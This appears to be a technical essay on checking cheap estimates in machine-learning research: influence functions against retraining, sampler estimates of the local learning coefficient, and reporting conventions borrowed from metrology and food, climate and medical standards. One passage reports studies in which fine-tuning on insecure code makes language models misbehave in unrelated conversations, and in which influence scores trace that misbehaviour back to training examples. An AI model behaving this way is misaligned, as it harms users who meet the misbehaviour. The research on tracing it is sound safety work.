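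Another reply, by Mlodozeniec and colleagues in 2025, attributes much of the disagreement to randomness in training. Suppose removing an example raises a query's loss by 0.001 on average, while changing the random seed typically moves it by 0.05. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.0005 would take 20,000 training runs with the example and 20,000 without. Basu and colleagues had this problem on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million images, where the correlations were below 0.15. When they trained the model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Low correlations with such a noisy reference are weak evidence against the formula. Hong and colleagues therefore removed half of the data at a time and averaged over 50 seeds, although a good result on large subsets doesn't prove that the scores of single examples are right.

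Noise is not the only reason influence estimates can differ from the results of retraining. Training often stops before reaching a minimum, at a point where the exact Hessian can have zero or negative eigenvalues, and a retrained network may settle in a different minimum. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that practical influence estimates are closer to another quantity, the *proximal Bregman response function*. This is roughly how the model would change if someone adjusted it to unlearn one example, with a penalty for moving far from its current parameters and outputs. On this view, an influence score can be a fairly accurate estimate of a different quantity from the one researchers usually name.

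The formula also adds up the effects of a group's members as if they were independent. Suppose removing one example would shift a parameter by 0.1, and the query's loss has a slope of −1 and a curvature of 4 at the parameter's current value. The formula predicts that the loss will change by −0.10 if that example is removed, and by −0.20 if an exact duplicate is removed too. Including the curvature changes these predictions to −0.08 and −0.12. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds this second-order term, which improved the rank correlation with retraining in all six of the paper's small-scale settings, by up to 0.67. The paper built its groups from similar examples, for which simple addition is known to fail, so the gain may be smaller for random groups.

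They then selected 5% of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection on six of seven tasks, though some of the differences were tiny. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 19% with ordinary influence scores, 47% with random selection and 53% with the interaction term. Both influence methods used the same curvature approximation, so it can't account for the difference between them.

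### What researchers can check in language models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to about 50 billion parameters. Nobody can compute the exact Hessian of such a model, or retrain it once for each example, so researchers check the lower tiers on smaller models or with different tests.

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by making many small random changes to the trained parameters, using the kind of stochastic-gradient sampling described in the next section, and recording the losses each time. The *Bayesian influence* of a training example on a query is the negative covariance of their losses, so an example counts as influential if its loss rises and falls with the query's. For well-behaved models with one clear minimum, the leading term of this covariance is the classical formula. The sampler setting that keeps the parameters near their trained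 values plays the same role as damping.

On an image classifier with about two million parameters, Bayesian influence functions matched EK-FAC, and both beat gradient similarity and TRAK. Scores varied substantially between repeats of the whole experiment, however. Kreer and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts:

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
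|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian figure is the best from a wide search over the sampler's settings. The researchers attribute the gap to the sampler and expect to close it. EK-FAC scores only 0.023 higher than gradient similarity, so its curvature correction helped very little in this test. These scores are also not comparable with Hong and colleagues', because Kreer and colleagues define the LDS by correlating predictions and outcomes across queries within each subset, while Hong and colleagues correlate them across subsets for each query.

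On the largest Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small number of queries. Kreer and colleagues could not feasibly retrain models of that size, so the speedup was measured on models for which nobody has compared the two methods' accuracy.

In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues used a different test. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For queries that only the first model got right, they checked whether the ten training sentences that each method scored highest contained what they had removed. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The best methods' top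 ten contained the right construction up to 86% of the time for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", on which ordinary keyword search scored 100%.

The model can still have learned something relevant from a sentence without the target, so a low percentage doesn't prove that the influence scores are wrong. Many of the sentences without the target contained related constructions, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a query about "the boy hurt himself". The study used one training seed and searched a sample of about five million sentences.

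### One name for several procedures

Sindlinger and colleagues did not use EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction because, in their experience, it did not clearly improve attribution. This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' results, but the two teams used different versions of K-FAC. Sindlinger and colleagues adapted theirs to randomly compressed gradients and scaled every gradient to the same length. They disclose both choices and report that, as a side effect, the scaling gave very short texts extra weight. For factual queries, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

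"EK-FAC" is also ambiguous, because it can use either the empirical or the true Fisher matrix. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) specifies "EK-FAC, empirical Fisher" in a table of settings. The empirical Fisher estimates curvature from the words that came next in the training text, while the true Fisher uses words sampled from the model's own predictions. According to the paper, the choice should not matter much, partly because it uses only the ranking of sentences, not the size of their scores. That is a good reason if the two matrices differ mainly by a constant factor, but the ranking can also change if they differ in the relative curvature of different directions.

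*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports fitting EK-FAC only on the model's feed-forward layers and leaving the remaining settings at the defaults of Kronfluence, a widely used software package. A reader would need the package's version number to look up those defaults. In the same package, Kreer and colleagues switched from EK-FAC to gradient similarity by changing one option from "ek-fac" to "identity". A tier statement for their language-model result could read: "We computed EK-FAC scores with Kronfluence, fitted on the fine-tuning data. The scores had an LDS of 0.22, based on 100 models fine-tuned on random halves of the data, with correlations taken across queries."

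### Finding the data behind misalignment

Safety researchers can sometimes test influence scores by using them to choose training data. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations (*emergent misalignment*). *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced this misbehaviour in every setting, and that training only on the most influential examples made it worse. With the insecure code, training on the full dataset produced an "evil" score near 1%, and training on the selected subset produced scores about ten times higher. Scores based on a concept inside the model worked better than classical influence functions, so the choice of what to trace mattered as well as the Hessian.

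These experiments test whether the scores identify a harmful group of examples, which is enough to filter a dataset, but they don't validate the score of any one example. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that influence scores could identify data that raised or lowered the rate of misalignment, but the most and least influential examples were not the same for every model. It found no clear evidence that models from the same family agreed more closely. The researchers caution that this might be due to how they computed influence, because measuring the true effect of each example would have required retraining that takes a great deal of compute.

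## Minibatch sampling for the local learning coefficient

Influence functions are most sensitive to errors in flat directions, where the loss hardly rises. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures this flatness directly, as how much room there is around a trained solution before the loss goes up. It can't be computed exactly for almost any network, so researchers estimate it by starting a random walk at the solution and recording how much the loss rises along the way. The walk always produces an estimate, but it is hard to know whether that estimate is accurate.

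### Room around a solution

Consider all the parameter settings near a trained solution whose loss is within a tolerance t of the solution's own. As t shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

V(t) ∝ t<sup>λ</sup>,

and the exponent λ is the LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate it with two losses that each have two parameters. For w₁² + w₂², halving the tolerance halves the area, so λ is 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ stays at zero along both axes, so halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the area, and λ is 1/4. If the loss curves upward in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters, however sharp the curve. A lower value means that more of the nearby settings work almost equally well, which makes the solution simpler in the sense that it takes less information to specify.

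Interpretability researchers track the LLC during training because changes in it tend to coincide with changes in a model's behaviour. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used it in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* to explain why some small models first learn a general method and later replace it with memorised answers. They argue that a model's internal structure determines how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and therefore how safe it is.

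### The estimator

The standard estimator is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of sampled parameters − loss at the solution).

Within a neighbourhood of the solution, the probability of sampling the parameters w is proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where L(w) is their average loss on the n data points. The *inverse temperature* β controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/ln n.

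With a million data points, ln n is 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. If the loss is 0.5000 at the solution and averages 0.5010 over the samples, the estimate is 72,400 × 0.0010, or about 72. An error of 0.0001 in the average loss would change the estimate by about 7.

The quantity being estimated is the exponent λ. The reference procedure samples fully from this distribution inside a fixed neighbourhood. Sumio Watanabe proved that, under certain technical conditions, the resulting estimate is unbiased in the limit of unlimited data.

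### What the practical version replaces

The usual surrogate is *stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics*, or SGLD. It starts at the solution w* and repeatedly changes the parameters by

(η/2) × [−nβ × (gradient of the loss on a minibatch) + γ(w* − w)] + noise.

A minibatch is a small part of the data. The first term moves the parameters towards lower loss, the second pulls them back towards the solution with strength γ, and the noise has variance η, the step size. A *chain* is the sequence of parameters this produces. Researchers discard its early part, the *burn-in*, and average the losses over the rest.

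| Theory | Practice | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed neighbourhood | A pull towards the solution | Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a suitable pull gives the same λ |
| β = 1/ln n | Often another value that gives stabler chains | Estimates change with β |
| Full sampling | A few thousand steps from the solution | Chains that are too short give low estimates |
| Gradients from all the data | Gradients from a minibatch | Extra noise |
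| A check that accepts or rejects each step | No check | Bias that depends on the step size |

Lau and colleagues took two more shortcuts. They averaged the minibatch losses they had already computed for the gradients, instead of evaluating the whole dataset again. They also shuffled the data once and split it into minibatches, although their pseudocode calls for a random minibatch at every step. This second shortcut is the same one that causes problems in private training.

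A model with one parameter shows what the missing check can do. Suppose its loss is a simple parabola, so the true λ is 1/2, and let k be nβ times the curvature. With full gradients and a negligible pull, a long chain gives

λ̂ = ½ / (1 − ηk/4).

At ηk = 0.01 the estimate is 0.501, close to the true value of 0.5. It rises to 0.67 at ηk = 1 and 1.0 at ηk = 2, and the chain diverges at ηk = 4 or above. Very small steps can make the estimate too low. At ηk = 0.001, a chain has reached only 63% of its eventual variance after 1,000 steps, and the losses at that point give a λ of about 0.32. A strong pull also lowers the estimate, halving it when γ equals k.

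Nobody has a comparable formula for real networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the SGLD estimator as probably biased even with unlimited data, by an amount that depends on the step size, and lists measuring that bias as an open problem.

### The early evidence

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on *deep linear networks*, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. The function these networks compute is trivial, but the flat regions around their solutions are complicated, and mathematicians have derived the networks' learning coefficients. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

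The theoretical value in these tests was the smallest LLC of any perfect solution, while each estimate was for a randomly chosen perfect solution. The tests therefore compared each estimate with a lower bound on the correct value. Lau and colleagues expected the difference to be small but said they did not know this for certain.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) tested the minibatch shortcut more directly by comparing SGLD with a sampler that uses the whole dataset and accepts or rejects each step. On a network with fewer than a thousand parameters, the two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD needed far less computation on the large ones. Furman and Lau ran the comparison because, as they acknowledge, using minibatches gives up the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.

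This is good evidence that minibatches did little harm in that network, but weaker evidence about other settings. Both samplers used a step size of 0.00001, and an accept-or-reject check rejects few steps when they are small enough. Both samplers would also have shared any error from short chains or from the pull towards the solution.

Lau and colleagues' own results contain signs of trouble. They chose one step size for each size class of network, and then calculated how often a check would have accepted the steps. Most averages were high, but some networks had much lower ones, which they say may indicate poor estimates. Some chains "blew up" to infinite values. (Their appendix recommends an acceptance rate of 0.90 to 0.95 but prints the advice the wrong way round. It tells readers to increase the step size when acceptance is too low, which would lower it further.)

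### Samplers tested against exact answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) ran a stricter test in *From Global to Local*. They constructed solutions of deep linear networks whose exact LLC they could calculate, so they did not need a lower bound. The "special" solutions were the most degenerate, meaning that the loss is flat in the most ways, and the "generic" ones were usually less degenerate. They ran five samplers for 50,000 steps each, in networks with up to about 100 million parameters for the special solutions and 10,000 for the generic ones.

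Plain SGLD's estimates of the coefficient were accurate at generic solutions but consistently too low at special ones. In the 10-million-parameter class, its average error came close to zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged. The average over the remaining runs is poor evidence of accuracy, since a user with one network and no known answer can't tell whether a run that didn't diverge gave a good estimate.

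Two samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, did better in large networks, where they were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and their estimates varied less. In small networks, both overestimated the LLC at generic solutions, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. Two samplers that use momentum performed best overall in those networks.

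Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, it returns absurdly high values or none. In a test on one attention head of a small language model, it gave consistent curves over training at several step sizes, while plain SGLD did not. The test had no true value to compare against, so it shows stability rather than accuracy.

They also prove that any deep linear network with more than one layer violates an assumption behind existing proofs that SGLD samples correctly, which is that the gradient grows no faster than in proportion to the distance from the solution. Theory therefore offers little reassurance for these networks. The sampler often works on them anyway, for reasons they call an open problem. Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of flatness that other networks can have, so a sampler that passes this benchmark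 could still fail on a transformer.

### What chain diagnostics can detect

Researchers who don't know the true coefficient have to judge a chain by its behaviour. The simplest diagnostic is a *trace plot*, which shows the loss at each step. The loss should climb from its value at the solution and then level off. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. Sudden spikes suggest that the steps are too large.

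*R-hat*, also called the Gelman–Rubin statistic, compares several chains. For long chains it is approximately

√(1 + variance of the chains' averages / average variance within a chain).

If the variance of the chain averages is 1 and the variance within chains is 4, R-hat is 1.12. Researchers commonly accept values below 1.1 or 1.2.

*Effective sample size* accounts for the correlation between consecutive steps. If each loss has a correlation ρ with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, N steps contain about as much information as N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent samples. With a correlation of 0.99, 12,000 steps are equivalent to about 60 independent samples.

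R-hat and effective sample size show whether chains agree and how precise their average is, but not whether the average is correct. In the one-parameter example, every chain with ηk = 2 would settle around an estimate of 1.0. The trace would be flat, R-hat would be close to 1, and a longer run would not help. LLC chains also all start at the same point, so they can agree only because none has moved far. The acceptance rate is more useful for detecting errors from large steps, but it does not show whether a chain is too short.

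Chains can also leave the solution. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a negative estimate means the chain spent much of its time at losses below that of the starting point, so the starting point was not a true minimum. In the earlier example with nβ of 72,400, drifting to a region with a loss 0.0002 lower would give an estimate of about −14. A chain that drifted to a slightly worse solution would give a positive estimate, which could look normal. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull to keep the chain in place, but each can also stop it from exploring enough.

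### What readers can check in one well-documented study

Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters to predict the outputs of linear equations from examples, varying the number of different equations in the training data. The models memorised the equations when there were few and learned a general method, ridge regression, when there were many. At intermediate numbers, models approached the general method and then moved away from it. The proposed explanation requires the memorised solution to become more complex as the number of equations grows, until it is more complex than the general one. The estimates of the local learning coefficient showed this pattern.

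An appendix gives almost every sampling setting: eight chains of 4,000 steps with the first 2,500 discarded, a step size of 0.00005, γ of 0.01, nβ of 30 and minibatches of 1,024. It also shows how the estimates changed with step size and temperature, and includes sample trace plots.

The first is the temperature. Carroll and colleagues give n/ln n as the optimal value of nβ and say they went as close to it as stable sampling allowed. If n is the 153.6 million sequences used in training, the optimum is about 8.1 million, or 270,000 times what they used. If n is the minibatch size, the optimum is about 148, or five times what they used.

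A reader can also work out how far the chains could travel. In a perfectly flat direction, where only the pull limits movement, a parameter would eventually reach a typical distance of 1/√0.01, or 10. In 4,000 steps, the noise moves it only about √(4,000 × 0.00005), or 0.45. The pull would need millions of steps to take effect, so in such directions the step size and chain length, rather than γ, set the size of the neighbourhood. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, what determines the region that chains explore in practice is a central question in explaining why the samplers work.

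The drift between the early and late parts of the chains was below 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22. Most chains were far from converged by a stricter test, the Geweke diagnostic. Carroll and colleagues disregarded this test because it reacts to tiny trends, which is reasonable if the drift is small compared with the differences between models. They state that the final checkpoints of models trained on few equations had not fully converged. These checkpoints are the low end of the main comparison, so if their losses were still rising, some of the reported increase in complexity could come from the sampling.

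A tier statement for this study could read: "We estimated the LLC with minibatch SGLD (eight chains of 4,000 steps, nβ = 30, step size 0.00005, γ = 0.01). Chains for the final models with few equations had not fully converged. Comparisons with known values exist only for simpler networks."

### Absolute values and rankings

We have little reason to trust the absolute value of an LLC estimate for a language model. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) re-estimated the LLC of one trained model while changing only the sampler's settings, and the results varied by orders of magnitude. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports values in the hundreds for the Pythia language models, which have millions to billions of parameters. Lau and colleagues got about 1,000 for a classifier of handwritten digits with 1.9 million parameters. The studies used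 different settings, so their figures are not comparable, and the lower values for Pythia do not show that those models are simpler than the digit classifier.

The temperature may change which quantity is being estimated. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* could not get stable estimates at the theoretical temperature and accepts that its values are meaningful only up to the effect of the temperature chosen. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, argue that practical estimates describe a simplified version of the data without its weaker patterns, and that the temperature controls how much detail remains. On this view, two estimates at different temperatures can both be correct because they measure different things.

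Rankings are more trustworthy than the values, and they are what most studies need. Lau and colleagues found that an image classifier had a lower estimated LLC when they trained it with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum. They didn't know the true values, so they kept the sampler's settings the same within each comparison. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often pairs of estimates were in the right order. For the two adaptive samplers, some step sizes that were too small to give accurate values still gave a reliable order.

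However, using the same settings does not guarantee a correct ranking. In the one-parameter example, the true LLC is 1/2 whatever the curvature, but the error depends on curvature. If one solution has ηk = 0.5 and another has four times the curvature, the same sampler estimates the LLC as 0.57 for the first and 1.0 for the second. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the second is more complex. The varied acceptance rates in Lau and colleagues' tests show that one step size can suit some networks much better than others.

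A researcher can test for this by repeating the comparison at a different step size and checking whether the order stays the same. Carroll and colleagues looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stayed level, and published the plots for some models and checkpoints.

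## Reporting standards from metrology, statistics and other fields

Food laboratories, climate agencies and medical researchers also use cheaper procedures when the proper one is too expensive, and they have written rules for reporting this. Some rules only require naming the procedure. Others also require evidence that it agrees with a better one, or an estimate of the remaining error. A good tier statement includes all three, and each can be borrowed from a field that already uses it.

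### Naming the quantity and the procedure

Metrology, the science of measurement, has the most precise terms. Eight international organisations maintain them in OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM, 2012). Its word for the estimand is *measurand*, defined as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition defined it as the quantity "subject to measurement", which could mean whatever the instrument responded to. In one of the VIM's examples, someone wants to know a steel rod's length at 20 °C but measures it at 23 °C. The warmer rod is longer by a few hundredths of a millimetre per metre, so the result needs a correction. An evaluator who tests a chatbot at sampling temperature 0 when users get temperature 1 has a similar problem but no known formula for the correction.

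The VIM also distinguishes a *measurement method*, which is a generic description, from a *measurement procedure*, which is detailed enough for another operator to follow and includes every calculation. By these definitions, "mean ablation" and "EK-FAC" are methods, not procedures.

Machine translation researchers learned this from their standard score, BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in a human one. Software must first split both texts into words, and programs differ in how they do it. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post found differences of up to 1.8 points between commonly used configurations. Post released a program called SacreBLEU, which handles the word-splitting itself and prints a signature with each score, such as:

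`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`

The signature lists the number of human translations, the treatment of capital letters, the word-splitting rule, two details of the formula and the software version. Researchers can paste it into a footnote, and readers can compare two scores on the same test set if their signatures match.

Summarisation researchers had no such convention for ROUGE, a similar score. In *Rogue Scores* (2023), Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand papers and found that they routinely omitted important settings, so most of the scores were irreproducible. Grusky also concluded that thousands of papers had used defective software packages that produced wrong scores. With a signature, later readers could have identified which scores to distrust.

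Greenhouse gas inventories use a coarser label. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) sorts methods for estimating a country's emissions into three tiers. The simplest calculation multiplies the amount of an activity by an emission factor, for example tonnes of steel produced by tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. Tier 1 uses a default factor from the IPCC's guidelines, Tier 2 uses one specific to the country, and Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements at individual plants. Countries report in a standard table which tier they used for each category of emissions.

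The choice of tier can change an emissions estimate a lot. CCSI, a research centre at Columbia University, estimated emissions from the German iron and steel industry using the IPCC's tiers and a country-specific method. All of these methods were allowed, but their results for the same categories differed significantly.

The IPCC guidelines ask countries to use higher-tier methods mainly for *key categories*, the ones that matter most to the national total. IIED (2023), a guide to national greenhouse gas inventories, discusses the choice of tier together with the limited capacity of the least developed countries. AI developers could similarly reserve their most resource-intensive procedure for the few results that a safety claim depends on.

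### Linking the procedure to a reference

A shopkeeper's scale is trustworthy because someone checked it against a test weight, which a laboratory had checked against a more accurate weight, and so on up to a national standard. OIML's vocabulary calls this *metrological traceability*. It requires a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds uncertainty.

An automated judge can have a similar chain. Suppose it agrees with two trained labellers on 95% of responses, and the labellers agree with a panel of experts on 95% of the same responses. The judge may then agree with the experts on as few as 90%. A paper that reports only the first figure omits the link between the labellers and the experts. The vocabulary also requires anyone specifying the reference to state when it was used, which matters for a judge whose vendor may update it without notice.

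Codex Alimentarius, the food standards programme of two United Nations agencies, classifies methods by how they relate to a reference:

| Type | What it means | Codex example |
|---|---|---|
| I, defining | The value exists only in terms of this method | Loss on drying |
| II, reference | The one method recommended for disputes and calibration | Potentiometric method for halides |
| III, alternative approved | Meets the criteria for inspection and regulation | Volhard or Mohr method for chlorides |
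| IV, tentative | Traditional or new, with acceptance criteria not yet determined | Chlorine by X-ray fluorescence |

Loss on drying is the share of its weight that a sample loses when heated in a prescribed way. Most of the loss is water, but other substances can evaporate too, and some water can stay behind. Measuring the water directly would not give a more accurate loss on drying, because water content is a different quantity. A benchmark score is also a Type I quantity if it describes only performance on the benchmark's questions, with its prompt and scoring rule.

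The committee picks the reference method (Type II) from among the approved Type III methods. The reference method is used to settle disputes between laboratories that used different approved methods, so it does not have to be perfect. Jailbreak researchers could likewise choose a reference judge without first proving that it is always right. Most new judges would start as Type IV.

Codex asks for extra evidence when only one laboratory has validated a method. One option is a recovery study, in which the laboratory adds a known amount of a substance to a sample and checks how much the method detects. An evaluator could test a judge similarly by mixing known harmful responses into a batch and counting how many the judge flags.

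Medicine has a clear example of why this evidence matters. Some irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them, treating suppression as a surrogate endpoint for survival. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. The drugs increased deaths. Of the 755 patients taking them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

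CONSORT-Surrogate, a checklist published in 2024, covers reports of trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. Researchers who follow it identify the outcome as a surrogate, name the outcome it replaces, explain why they used it, and either give evidence that it is valid or state that there is none. Stating that there is no evidence would be especially useful in AI papers, because a sentence such as "nobody has compared this judge with human labels" requires no extra experiments.

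### Quantifying the remaining error

The VIM has a companion, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM. It asks people to correct every significant bias they know about, and then to list the remaining sources of uncertainty in an *uncertainty budget*. They express each source as a standard deviation, called a standard uncertainty. If the sources are independent and u<sub>i</sub> is the effect of source i on the result, the combined uncertainty is

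u = √(u<sub>1</sub>² + u<sub>2</sub>² + …).

Doubling u gives an interval with a confidence level of roughly 95% in many common cases.

An uncertainty budget has two kinds of entry. *Type A* entries are estimated statistically from repeated measurements, and *Type B* entries are estimated from anything else, such as a calibration certificate, published values or experience. Either type can describe random or systematic error, but a budget can't include a bias that nobody has noticed. Most confidence intervals in AI papers reflect only Type A estimates of sampling error, so they leave out whatever the researchers know about their judge from other sources.

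*Definitional uncertainty* comes from limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured, and no measurement of that quantity can have a smaller uncertainty. Suppose a chatbot's refusal rate is 90% if partial compliance counts as refusal and 84% if it does not. If the evaluator has not said which definition applies, testing more prompts will not remove the difference of 6 percentage points.

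OIML's vocabulary also has a test for whether two results can refer to the same measurand. They are *compatible* if they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the uncertainty of their difference. Suppose two laboratories report refusal rates of 90% and 80% for one model, with independent standard uncertainties of 1.9 and 2.0 points. The uncertainty of the difference is √(1.9² + 2.0²), or about 2.8 points. The 10-point gap is more than three times that, so at least one laboratory probably underestimated its uncertainty, or the two measured different things.

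Codex sets limits on a method's error before anyone chooses the method, and it ties them to the legal limit being enforced. The limit for lead in fruit juice is 0.05 mg/kg. An acceptable method must be able to detect lead at 0.01 mg/kg and quantify it at 0.02 mg/kg. Codex also predicts how much results from different laboratories should vary. For concentrations of at least 0.1 mg/kg, the predicted relative standard deviation, in per cent, is

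2 × C<sup>−0.1505</sup>,

where C is the concentration as a fraction of the sample's weight. At 1 mg/kg, C is 10<sup>−6</sup> and the prediction is 16%. A method passes if its actual variation is no more than twice the prediction. Lead in juice falls below the formula's range, so Codex uses a fixed prediction of 22%, which allows 44%.

AI evaluators could set limits for judges in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses is accurate enough to test whether a model fails 20% of the time, but not whether it fails less than 0.1% of the time. Codex's usual rule is that the detection limit should be at most a tenth of the legal limit. By analogy, the second test would need a judge that wrongly flags at most 0.01% of harmless responses.

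The standards compare as follows:

| Standard | Names the procedure | Evidence linking it to a reference | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIM and GUM | In full, with the calculation | A chain of calibrations, for any result called traceable | Itemised budget |
| Codex | Method and type | Required for Type III; Type I has nothing to link to | Limits on the method's error |
| IPCC tiers | Tier for each category | Reasons for choosing the method | Estimates of uncertainty |
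| CONSORT-Surrogate | Surrogate and the outcome it replaces | Required, or a statement that there is none | No separate figure |
| SacreBLEU signature | In full, as a string | None | Optional, for sampling error only |

### A tier statement for an invented refusal test

The numbers and names in this example are invented. A company wants to know how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests. Its evaluators randomly sample 1,000 of the harmful requests users sent in June and collect five responses to each at temperature 1.0, the setting users get. They allow 4,096 tokens per response, and 30 of the 5,000 responses reach that limit. A judge model, RefusalCheck 2.1, labels 87.4% of the responses as refusals.

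To measure the judge's errors, two people label other responses from the same chatbot until they have 400 refusals and 400 compliant responses. The judge recognises 96% of the refusals and mistakes 10% of the compliant responses for refusals. The correction used earlier for attack success rates gives

(0.874 − 0.10) / (0.96 − 0.10) = 0.90.

The corrected refusal rate is therefore 90.0%, and its uncertainty budget has three entries:

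| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of requests and randomness of responses | Type A | 1.1 |
| Judge's error rates, estimated from 800 labels | Type A | 1.0 |
| Mistakes in the human labels | Type B | 1.2 |
| Combined | | 1.9 |

The uncorrected rate has a standard error of 0.93 points, which allows for the repeated responses to each request. The correction divides the rate by 0.86, which raises this error to 1.1 points. The second entry comes almost entirely from the 96%, because most of the responses are refusals. For the third entry, the evaluators judge from earlier projects that labelling mistakes could shift the result by up to 2 points either way, with all shifts in that range equally plausible. A uniform distribution over that range has a standard deviation of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points.

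Doubling the combined figure gives a margin of 3.8 points. Had the evaluators ignored the judge's errors, they would have reported 87.4% with a margin of 1.9, an interval that does not even contain their corrected estimate. The full tier statement could read:

> The refusal rate was 90.0% ± 3.8 points (about 95% confidence) for harmful requests that users sent in June. This automated test is a surrogate for expert review. We drew 1,000 requests at random and collected five responses to each at temperature 1.0, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (30 of 5,000 responses reached it). We classified the responses in July with RefusalCheck 2.1. On 800 responses labelled by two people, it correctly classified 96% of refusals and misclassified 10% of compliant responses as refusals. The refusal rate before correcting for these errors was 87.4%.

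Each field comes from one of the standards:

| Field | Borrowed from |
|---|---|
| Which requests the rate covers | Measurand, in the VIM |
| "Surrogate for expert review" | CONSORT-Surrogate |
| Number of requests and responses, temperature, output limit | Measurement procedure, in the VIM |
| Judge's name and version | SacreBLEU signature |
| Date of the judge's run | Traceability, in the VIM |
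| Judge's error rates | Codex criteria and CONSORT-Surrogate |
| Margin of 3.8 points | Uncertainty budget, in the GUM |

The statement is too long for a table of results, but a signature in the style of SacreBLEU would fit in a footnote:

`items:1000|resp:5|temp:1.0|max:4096|judge:refusalcheck-2.1|tpr:0.96|fpr:0.10`

Readers can use the numbers in the statement to check and adapt the calculation. For example, the 30 responses that reached the limit could change the corrected rate by at most 0.7 points.

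Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's compliance rate on each kind of harmful request by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, they print 0.0115 for violence and extremism and 0.0012 for sexual content, but the refusal rates and frequencies in the same table give 0.0015 and 0.0090, which reverses the order of the two categories. Readers can find this mistake only because Yu and colleagues printed the inputs.

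### Missing references and misleading labels

Metrologists accept that some quantities have no separate reference procedure. OIML's vocabulary defines an *ordinal quantity* by the conventional procedure used to measure it. Examples are Rockwell hardness, the octane number of petrol and a patient's rating of pain from zero to five. According to the vocabulary, people can rank such quantities, but differences and ratios between them have no physical meaning.

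This rule would disqualify many averages of harm scores. Nobody has shown that going from 1 to 2 on a 1-to-5 scale adds as much harm as going from 4 to 5. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

When the procedure defines the result, as with a Type I method in food analysis, the statement can say so and add results under other defensible definitions, as in multiverse analysis. When a reference exists in theory but nobody can run it, as with the local learning coefficient, the statement can report diagnostics for the sampling chains and explain that they do not detect every bias.

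Readers may also mistake a high tier for proof of accuracy. According to OIML's vocabulary, traceability does not guarantee an uncertainty small enough for the purpose or "an absence of mistakes". A lower tier can even give the better answer. In the earlier test with 50 prompts, the standard error would be 4.9 points even if an expert judged every response correctly. The automated test in the invented example has a combined uncertainty of 1.9 points. Reporting only the tier would make the expert's result look stronger.

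Numbered labels add to the confusion because fields number them in different directions. The IPCC's Tier 1 is its simplest method, while a Codex Type I method defines the quantity it measures. In an AI paper, "Tier 1" alone could mean either the reference procedure or the simplest surrogate, so describing the procedure in words is safer.

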